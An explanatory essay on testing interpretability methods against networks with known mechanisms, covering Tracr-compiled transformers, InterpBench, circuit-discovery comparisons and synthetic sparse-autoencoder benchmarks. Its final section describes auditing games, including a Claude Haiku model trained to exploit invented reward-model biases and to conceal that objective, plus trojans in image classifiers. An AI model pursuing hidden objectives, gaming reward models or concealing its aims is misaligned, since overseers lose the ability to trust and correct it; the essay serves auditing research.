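# Validating Interpretability Methods on Models with Known Mechanisms

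## Why interpretability needs tests with a known answer

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose the network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm it runs. Training produces that algorithm, which exists only as a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. An interpretability method inspects the network's internals and returns a claim about the computation, for example that a few dozen parts of the network do its addition.

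Much of the demand for claims about a model's mechanisms comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that developers most need to look inside a model when it may have aims that its outputs hide. It adds that they may also need to do so to establish that a capability is absent, since tests of behaviour can only show that one is present. A claim about a mechanism is useful for these purposes only if it is right, and nobody has a record of the right answer for an ordinary trained network.

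### Components, circuits and features

Most current research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

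Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that a head working at the end of a sentence can fetch a name from its beginning. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process each position separately with a nonlinear function, and often seem to handle the recall of facts. If h is the residual stream, and one ignores a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

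hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part.

Because the contributions add up, what a component writes into the stream can influence every later layer, not just the next one. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an arrow wherever one component's output can reach another. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that a researcher holds responsible for one task, and circuit discovery is the automated search for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 attention heads and MLP layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 1,188 in the larger Qwen3 4B. Even Gemma's 234 components allow more than 26,000 possible connections.

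*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes components as places where computation happens and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. One such variable might be whether a text is in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers therefore usually look for features as directions in the space of activations rather than as single neurons. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept.

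### Ablation and interchange interventions

Recording activations shows what information is present at some point in a network, but not whether the network uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. To find out what information a network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output.

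Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If the network then fails at the task, the component mattered. Removing any part of a network is likely to cause some loss, so Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Researchers also ablate everything outside a circuit to measure its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's output.

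An interchange intervention replaces a component's value with one from another run instead of deleting it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the network on "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" while giving one component its value from the Italian run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not explain the processing that the prompts share, such as how the network determines that the answer should be a city.

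Both techniques show that a component is relevant, but not what it does. They can also mislead about relevance. When experimenters ablate an attention head, later components sometimes partly compensate, so a head that is normally important may appear unimportant. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover.

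### Plausible explanations and the missing answer key

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects equivalent results for neural networks, in which interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They include sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and several other families of methods. Statistical corrections like those that would have fixed the salmon analysis do not remove all of these cases.

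In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then described each dictionary entry, and the researchers scored the description by how well it identified the tokens that activated the entry. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the scores were closest in the larger models.

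The autoencoders still have some value. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while in the random models they stayed tied to one token or a few. The score researchers had been using to judge their dictionaries did not reflect that difference.

Comparison with a random network can expose a method that reports findings where there is nothing to find, but it can't show that the method's findings are right when there is something. Testing that requires knowing the true mechanism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 feature directions they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case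 in real models, all four designs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Without the known answer, the four would have looked equally good. Activations from a real language model come with no known answer, so Korznikov and colleagues could only compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions they had held close to random starting values. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the constrained versions scored 0.87. These similar scores show that the measure is weak, but not how many of the model's features either version found, or whether the artificial data resembled the model's activations in the ways that matter.

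Circuits have the same problem. Li and Subramani applied two circuit discovery methods to the same models and tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task, and without a known answer there is no direct way to tell which method came closer to the true circuit.

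Two explanations of a network may disagree without either being wrong. Large networks contain redundant pathways, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. Statisticians call a mechanism identifiable if the available observations and interventions are enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. When they are not, more data of the same kind will not help.

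### The same problem in gene networks

Systems biologists faced this difficulty some years before interpretability researchers did. The genes in a cell influence one another's activity, for instance when one gene codes for a protein that switches another on. A gene regulatory network is a directed graph of these influences, with an arrow from each controlling gene to each gene it controls. Network inference means estimating this graph from measurements of gene activity.

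The biological counterpart of ablation is the knockout, in which experimenters delete a gene and measure the rest. If gene C changes when they delete gene A, then C lies somewhere downstream of A. Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente (2010), in *From Knockouts to Networks*, explain why this doesn't show that A acts on C directly. If A controls B and B controls C, deleting A will disturb C as well, and the results may look just like those from a network with an additional direct arrow from A to C. Their algorithm lowers its confidence in the direct arrow whenever an indirect path could account for the effect. They justify this on the grounds that simple chains are much more common than three-gene loops, though they acknowledge that real networks contain more such loops than chance would produce. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about what biological networks are usually like, and it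 will sometimes remove a real connection. Someone tracing a circuit through a transformer's layers must also decide whether a connection is direct or relayed.

Biologists have the harder job in some respects, because their measurements are noisy and often cover the activity of genes but not the proteins through which genes influence each other. An interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly and repeat an intervention at will. But both fields lack a known correct answer to test their methods against. Pinna and colleagues note that maps of even the best-studied biological networks include false connections and omit many real ones, so a method would be penalized for finding a real connection that hasn't been discovered yet.

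The biologists' remedy was the in silico network, a simulated gene network whose connections are known because the experimenters specified them. Scorers treat the list of these connections as the true answer, or gold standard. In *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, a report on one round of the DREAM open competition series, Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that the organisers gave up some realism to obtain a known truth.

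### Scoring a recovered network

Even with a gold standard, the most obvious percentages can make a method look better than it is. In a network of 100 genes, each gene could control any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 possible directed connections. If 200 are real, and a method finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the other 9,700, it reports 160 real connections and 970 false ones, so only about 14% of the connections it reports are real.

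| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real connections | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Absent connections | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,130 | 8,770 | 9,900 |

Even with a miss rate of only 20% and a false alarm rate of only 10%, just 160 of the 1,130 connections on the method's list are real, a precision of about 14%. A biologist who tested them all in the laboratory would find that about six out of seven were false. Precision is low because real connections are rare. A tenth of the 9,700 absent connections is 970, while four fifths of the 200 real ones is only 160. The list is still about seven times better than guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time. Real connections are similarly rare in the 100-gene networks that Prill and colleagues describe, which had between 119 and 551 each.

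Most methods rank all possible connections from most to least confident without setting a cutoff, so scorers evaluate the ranking at every cutoff. Plotting the share of real connections found against the false alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real connection ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Plotting precision against the share of real connections found gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the AUPR. A perfect ranking again scores 1, but guessing scores only about the proportion of connections that are real, here 0.02.

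If the method in the example cannot rank connections within its flagged and unflagged groups, its AUROC is 0.85 and its AUPR is about 0.12. The two measures can also differ widely in real contests. *ENNET*, a paper on an inference method of that name, lists the results for DREAM's simulated 100-gene networks from 2008. On the first network, the winning team and the runner-up had fairly close AUROCs, 0.948 and 0.854, but their AUPRs were 0.694 and 0.209. AUPR is the stricter measure when true connections are rare, and they are rare in a transformer too if a circuit uses a few hundred of its 26,000 possible connections.

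### Three views on how to test

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to test their methods when they don't know the true mechanisms of the models they care about. Some build models with known mechanisms, either by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights with a tool such as Tracr or by training a network to follow a prescribed circuit, as in the InterpBench collection. They then check a method's output against the known mechanism part by part. Others train a language model to have a hidden habit or aim and challenge investigators to uncover it in what they call an auditing game. A third group prefers to test methods on ordinary trained models. They check whether a method's claims predict what the model will do under new inputs and interventions, and whether the method beats simpler tools at a practical job.

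Much of the disagreement is about whether a method's success on a network built to a design is evidence that it will work on a network that training shaped freely. The intended mechanism may also not be the real one, since a network may do its task by a route its makers did not intend, or by several routes at once. The scores are disputed too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two equally large circuits. The practical question is how much evidence, and of what kind, a developer or regulator should want before relying on an interpretability method to decide whether a model is safe to release.

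## The case for building models to a known design

Researchers who build their own test models put a computation, called a planted mechanism, into a network and record it as the answer key.

Early comparisons of circuit discovery methods used circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand in ordinary models, which takes less work than building a model to a known design. They often used a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit's task is indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked this circuit on 10,000 examples with interchange interventions on one component at a time. Interventions on components inside the circuit changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with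 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages leave out the first MLP layer, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied. Intervening on that layer changed the answer almost every time, so a method might well be right even if its results differ from this circuit.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

To plant a mechanism, researchers need a way to write down a computation that a transformer can carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language for this, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on sequences that hold one value for each position in a text. It starts with two, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences from them.

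In RASP, an elementwise operation computes each position's new value from the values already at that position, as an MLP layer does. It might write 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. A select operation compares two sequences and marks, for every pair of positions, whether the first position should read from the second. An aggregate operation then averages, for each position, the values at the positions it reads from. One select and one aggregate together roughly correspond to an attention head, and they are the only way to move information between positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

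The standard example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far have been "x":

```
is_x       = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The program runs as follows on the input "x a x b".

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | Values averaged | Output |
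|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. No training is involved. The compiler works in six steps:

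1. It draws the program as a graph. In frac_prevs, the tokens feed is_x, and is_x and the indices feed the output.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
3. It translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which acts as a lookup table for categories and as a piecewise linear approximation for numbers. A select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
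4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The translation of attention in step 3 is easiest to see in the formula for a single head. If x holds the residual stream, with one row per position, the head adds

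softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) x W_OV

to the stream. The matrix W_QK determines which positions each position reads from, and W_OV determines what the head copies and where it writes the result. The compiler builds W_QK from the select operation and W_OV from the aggregate. For frac_prevs, W_QK gives equal scores to all positions up to the current one, so the softmax spreads the head's attention evenly over them, and W_OV reads is_x and writes the average into the output's dimension.

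The compiled frac_prevs network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the inputs, and the other two hold is_x and the output. One MLP layer and one attention head perform the whole computation. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and has to start with attention, so the network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. A circuit discovery method should return the middle two.

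Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described, including sorting and checking for balanced brackets, though they had to rewrite a few. TracrBench, which Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer released in 2024, provides many more programs, written with the help of large language models.

### What makes compiled networks unnatural

Unlike trained weights, most compiled weights are zero, and so are most of a compiled network's activations. A compiled network also stores each variable separately, whereas real networks seem to store features in overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. A tool could do well on a compiled network by reading its activations one dimension at a time, and then fail on any trained model. Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer of three frac_prevs networks, using a measure of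 divergence that is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for a network trained by their own method, described below.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and RASP can't express the way many of the model's components nudge some of these probabilities up or down. Attention in RASP is also all-or-nothing, since a position either reads from another or doesn't. However, Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on a task sometimes arrive at the same solution as the RASP program, so a hand-written program can resemble what a model learns.

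In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They used a single matrix W to reduce the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. The network applies W whenever it writes to the stream and the transpose of W whenever it reads from it. They froze all the other weights and trained W to minimise the sum of two losses, one for wrong outputs and one for differences between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

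Compressing the frac_prevs model produced a plausible kind of superposition. The token "x", is_x and the output mostly had their own dimensions. The compressed network dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and stored the position indices in overlapping directions.

Compression worked less well for sorting. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs differed considerably from the original's. The compiled program stores each token's target position as a category, with one dimension per possible position, while the compressed network stored it as a number along a single dimension. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the network did, which made it a less accurate answer key. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression also leaves the network's structure unchanged, so components that did nothing before compression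 still do nothing.

### Training a network to follow a design

The alternative is to start from an ordinary transformer and train it to follow the program. Weiss and colleagues had already done a version of this with a program that counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. They trained a two-layer transformer on both the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns. The model reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. However, an attention pattern only shows where a head reads from, so matching it doesn't guarantee that the head carries the intended information.

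Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022, constrains the content as well. The experimenter assigns each variable V in the program to a set of components Π(V) in the network. During training, a base input b and a source input s go into both. In the program, V takes the value it would have had on the source. In the network, the components Π(V) do the same. Writing H for the program, N for the network and IntInv for the output after such an intervention, the loss is

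L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

summed over pairs of inputs, with V chosen at random each time.

Suppose an experimenter assigns the variable is_x in frac_prevs to an MLP layer, and tests this with the base input "x a x b" and the source input "a a x x". On the source, is_x is 0, 0, 1, 1. If the program runs on the base with these values for is_x, it outputs 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. The network has to produce the same four numbers on the base when the MLP layer's output is replaced with its output on the source. It can do this reliably for all pairs of inputs only if the layer carries the same information as is_x.

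This loss is weak because it includes no interventions on components without an assignment. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds the three nodes' values, and the assigned node computes 3x while the other two compute x + 2 and −x. The total is always right, even after an interchange intervention. With base 1 and source 4, the assigned node contributes 12 and the others 3 and −1, which makes 14, or 3 × 4 + 2. The loss is zero, yet the other two nodes both depend on the input and one of them supplies the "+ 2".

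Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a second loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

Here U is a component with no assignment and y_b is the correct output for the base. Replacing U's value with its value on another input should not change the output. In the example, giving the second node its source value of 6 changes the output from the correct 5 to 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, which the loss penalizes. A third loss penalizes incorrect outputs when there is no intervention.

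The strictness loss still lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant. If the three nodes computed 3x, 2 and 0, the network would pass every test, because a constant is the same on the source input as on the base input.

### InterpBench and its answer keys

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow compiled RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. The main evaluation covered 16 of the program-based models and the indirect object identification model. Their tasks include frac_prevs, removing repeated tokens and flagging spam by keyword. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled versions usually have one or two, to make room for components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues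 chose at random which heads to assign to the circuit. They trained each network until it passed every interchange test on held-out inputs, which took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

They then checked whether the trained networks followed the design by measuring how often an interchange intervention on each component changed the output. In networks trained without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit had large effects. In the 17 models trained with it, no component outside the circuit changed the output more than 9% of the time, and most never did. Components inside the circuit usually had large effects, and in 11 models they changed the output practically every time. In the model that copies its input, however, at least one component of the planted circuit had no measurable effect.

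These checks resemble the training objective, so it's not very surprising that the networks pass them. Ablation is a more independent test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components one at a time with their average values, the separation between inside and outside components held. When they replaced them with zero, it failed in some models. In the model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones, half of the outside components changed the output in at least 75% of cases. In the frac_prevs model, one outside component did so in 43% of cases. In the other 14 program-based models, no outside component changed the output in more than 12% of cases.

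Constant contributions would produce this pattern, since replacing a component's output with its average preserves a constant, while replacing the output with zero removes it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation, because setting a component to zero can put a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs.

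The results of ablating all the outside components together are harder to dismiss. When these components were replaced with averages, the 14 models that output categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The frac_prevs model, which outputs a number, almost never came within 0.05 of the right answer. It came within 0.25 in 84% of cases, but an error of 0.25 is large when the right answer is always between 0 and 1. Replacing many components at once is a drastic intervention that also degrades natural models. Still, training had intervened on only one outside component at a time, so the outside components could compensate for one another. Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, which they trained by intervening on a random half of the outside components at each step to discourage this.

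Gupta and colleagues assessed realism by comparing weights, as above, and by comparing how the networks respond to a circuit discovery method. They ran the method on compiled, SIIT-trained and ordinarily trained networks at a range of settings, ablated everything it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracies was 0.80 for the SIIT networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. Networks trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86, so strictness may reduce realism slightly, though the researchers consider that difference too small to support a firm claim, and I agree. These results suggest that SIIT networks are much more like ordinarily trained ones than compiled networks are, but each SIIT network still performs a single small task.

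### Five discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on the 16 program-based models and scored each method against the known circuits by its AUROC over connections.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output. It intervenes on each connection, measures how much the output changes, and discards the connection if the change is below a threshold. Subnetwork probing attaches an adjustable mask to every component and trains the masks to preserve the network's behaviour, with a penalty for each component that stays switched on. A second version masks connections instead.

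Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once without intervening on any of them. If m is the signal a connection carries on one input, m′ its signal on another, and L a measure of error in the output, the estimated effect of swapping them is

(m′ − m) · ∂L/∂m

EAP assumes that the error changes at a constant rate between m and m′. It needs only a few passes through the network, while ACDC needs a separate intervention for each connection it examines. The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, so it depends less on the slope at the starting point.

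ACDC did best overall. The table compares it with the other methods. The last column gives the estimated chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model exceeds the other method's, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.03 | 0.54 |
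| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on hand-found circuits, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed the version of subnetwork probing that selects components. That version was at some disadvantage because it doesn't select connections, so the scorers had to count a connection as found whenever it selected the components at both ends. ACDC only slightly outperformed the version that selects connections. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference.

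Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. When a network gets everything right by a wide margin, slightly changing a signal barely affects the error, even if replacing the signal would change the answer. A method that relies on the gradient at that point will then underestimate important connections. This could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did poorly while ACDC, which replaces the signal fully, did well. EAP with integrated gradients also samples points between the original signal and its replacement, where the gradient may be larger. If this explanation is right, the ranking of the methods partly reflects how the networks were trained.

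A later comparison gives some reason for caution about the ranking. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. The median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP with integrated gradients, 0.960 for plain EAP and about 0.85 for the two versions of subnetwork probing. Plain EAP was therefore close to the top on a typical model, but it did badly on some, which lowered its mean to 0.896. When Tan and colleagues scored circuits at ten fixed sizes instead of at every threshold, EAP with integrated gradients came first and ACDC fell behind two new methods they were testing.

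The high AUROCs also overstate how well all the methods perform, because only 5.7% of connections in the typical model belonged to the planted circuit. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method to return no more connections than the true circuit contained, ACDC's median precision was 71% and it found a median of 56% of the true connections. For EAP with integrated gradients, both medians were 58%.

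Of the 84 program-based models they considered from the collection, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one was defective. That leaves 35 models with different circuits, so averaging a method's results over the whole collection would count a few circuits many times. They also tried to make 30 new models from TracrBench programs with SIIT. Twenty-one failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which suggests that training a model to a known design is unreliable.

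Even so, knowing the mechanism lets researchers discover things they would miss in an ordinary model. For example, Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

### Planting features instead of circuits

InterpBench is not very useful for testing sparse autoencoders, because a network trained on a single small task has too few features to need separating. Researchers instead test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from feature directions they have chosen. No network produces these activations, so the test measures only whether the autoencoder can recover the chosen directions.

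In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four autoencoder designs found few of the true features. The researchers also ran an easier version in which every feature was equally common. They gave each autoencoder exactly as many dictionary entries as there were features and set it to use the correct number at a time. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet they accounted for about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only three of 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it fixes the number of active entries for every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

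In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more lifelike test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which one feature can be active only when another is, as a "golden retriever" feature might require a "dog" feature. They gave the autoencoders 4,096 entries because they reasoned that a real language model always has more features than an autoencoder has entries.

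Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each entry as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the data contained enough information to score higher. Matryoshka reconstructed the data relatively poorly, while another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed it best but was poor at recovering features.

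Because they controlled the data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could investigate why. They kept the features the same and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how much the features overlapped. With more overlap, Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved but its recovery of the features got worse, apparently because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Nobody could run this experiment on a language model, because the overlap can't be adjusted there.

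The two tests gave opposite results for Matryoshka, which was among the failures in one and performed best in the other. The tests differ in the number of dictionary entries relative to features, the structure of the data and the scoring, and it is unclear which difference is responsible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, the only design that did well for Korznikov and colleagues. They do show that several of their results match findings from language models, including Matryoshka's good detection but poor reconstruction. That is encouraging, although the language-model findings come from benchmarks whose reliability is in doubt.

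Planted features can also help with that problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies benchmarks to 35 autoencoders trained on the SynthSAEBench data and to three deliberately spoiled by randomising or shuffling their weights. It also includes a perfect autoencoder, which contains the first 4,096 true directions and returns their exact activations. A benchmark that measures feature recovery should rank the perfect autoencoder first and the spoiled ones last.

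### Whether failure on an easy model rules a method out

Researchers in this group argue that failure on a constructed model is informative, because if a method can't find a simple mechanism in a small network, there is little reason to trust it with a complicated one in a large network. None of them claims that success proves a method works on a real model, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues say that methods which fail on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most capable language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument for autoencoders. When autoencoders do badly on language models, their defenders can reply that real features may not be linear directions. The features in SynthSAEBench are linear directions by construction, and autoencoders still fall short on it.

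The argument depends on the constructed model being easier in every way that matters to the method, which isn't always so. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge in *Tracr* that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. The small gradients in InterpBench are a likely example. Its networks are far simpler than a language model, but they may be harder for a method that uses gradients. Plain EAP's poor performance on InterpBench is not enough evidence to discard it, particularly after the rerun. But Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers had already raised other problems with EAP, so the result may not be entirely an artefact.

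It is also unclear what should count as failing. No autoencoder recovers all the features in SynthSAEBench, and even ACDC misses over two fifths of the connections in a typical circuit when limited to returning the number of connections the circuit contains. Every method would fail if passing required perfect recovery, and nearly all would pass if it only required beating chance. In practice, researchers use these benchmarks to rank methods. The minimum-bar argument doesn't support that use, because the method that does better on an easy model could do worse on a hard one. A low score may also reflect an error in the answer key or a second circuit that does the same job.

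A failure is most persuasive when the experimenters can identify its cause and that cause is also present in real models. Matching Pursuit, for example, recovered features less well as they overlapped more. Features in language models probably overlap a great deal, so the method should have the same weakness there. The equivalent step for EAP would be to train InterpBench's networks less close to perfection and see whether EAP's scores recover.

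## The case for planting hidden behaviours in language models

An auditor who examines a language model before its release doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, and the model may behave well in every situation the auditor thinks to try. Finding a planted circuit in a small network that sorts tokens is a very different task. Some researchers therefore prefer the auditing game, in which investigators have to find a behaviour that someone has planted in a realistic language model, because it is more like a real audit. Researchers usually call such a model a "model organism", but "planted-behaviour model" is more descriptive.

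The experimenters know how they trained the model and what it does, but not how it does it. Suppose they give a model text saying that evaluators like chocolate in recipes and film recommendations at the end of answers, then train it to include both. A single internal variable for "what evaluators like" might produce both habits, or they might have separate mechanisms. The answer key lists only behaviours, so the experimenters can use it to check whether an investigator named the right behaviour, but not whether the feature or circuit the investigator cites as evidence produces it.

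Asking investigators to find a planted behaviour tests the whole investigation, from a tool's output to the investigator's conclusion. It also lets researchers directly compare white-box tools, which read a model's internals, with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. If careful prompting finds the behaviour as often as white-box tools do, an auditor has little practical reason to examine the model's internals.

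Researchers first planted hidden behaviours in image classifiers. They used trojans, such as a small patch that makes the network misclassify any picture containing it, or spurious cues, such as a mark that appears only on training pictures of one class. They then checked whether an explanation method pointed to the patch or the mark. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a later version of the idea, a red team trains two convolutional networks that perform almost identically, but trains one of them partly on harmful data. A blue team then has to identify which one. Blue teams that used adversarial attacks were always right when the red team gave them hints. Few of the methods carried over to language models, where the auditors also needed hints about what to look for.

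### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, which developers often train to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic errors, and an assistant that learns to exploit these errors will give high-scoring answers that people don't want.

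Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents, one of which described a fictional Oxford study. The documents covered 52 invented biases of reward models, including one towards chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on the biases, first by imitating example answers and then through reinforcement learning. They also trained it to conceal the objective. Concealment was consistent with the documents, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that attribute a model's behaviour to flaws in its training.

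A model trained like this might only have learned to exploit each reward-model bias separately. To test this, Marks and colleagues left a handful of biases out of the later training. Earlier training texts had described these biases, but the model was never trained to exploit them. If it exploited them anyway, it probably had a more general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Another check used biases that the model had never encountered. The researchers added a news article to the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, for example an academic reviewer. During training, the model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. This is decent evidence of a general aim, although it comes only from the model's behaviour.

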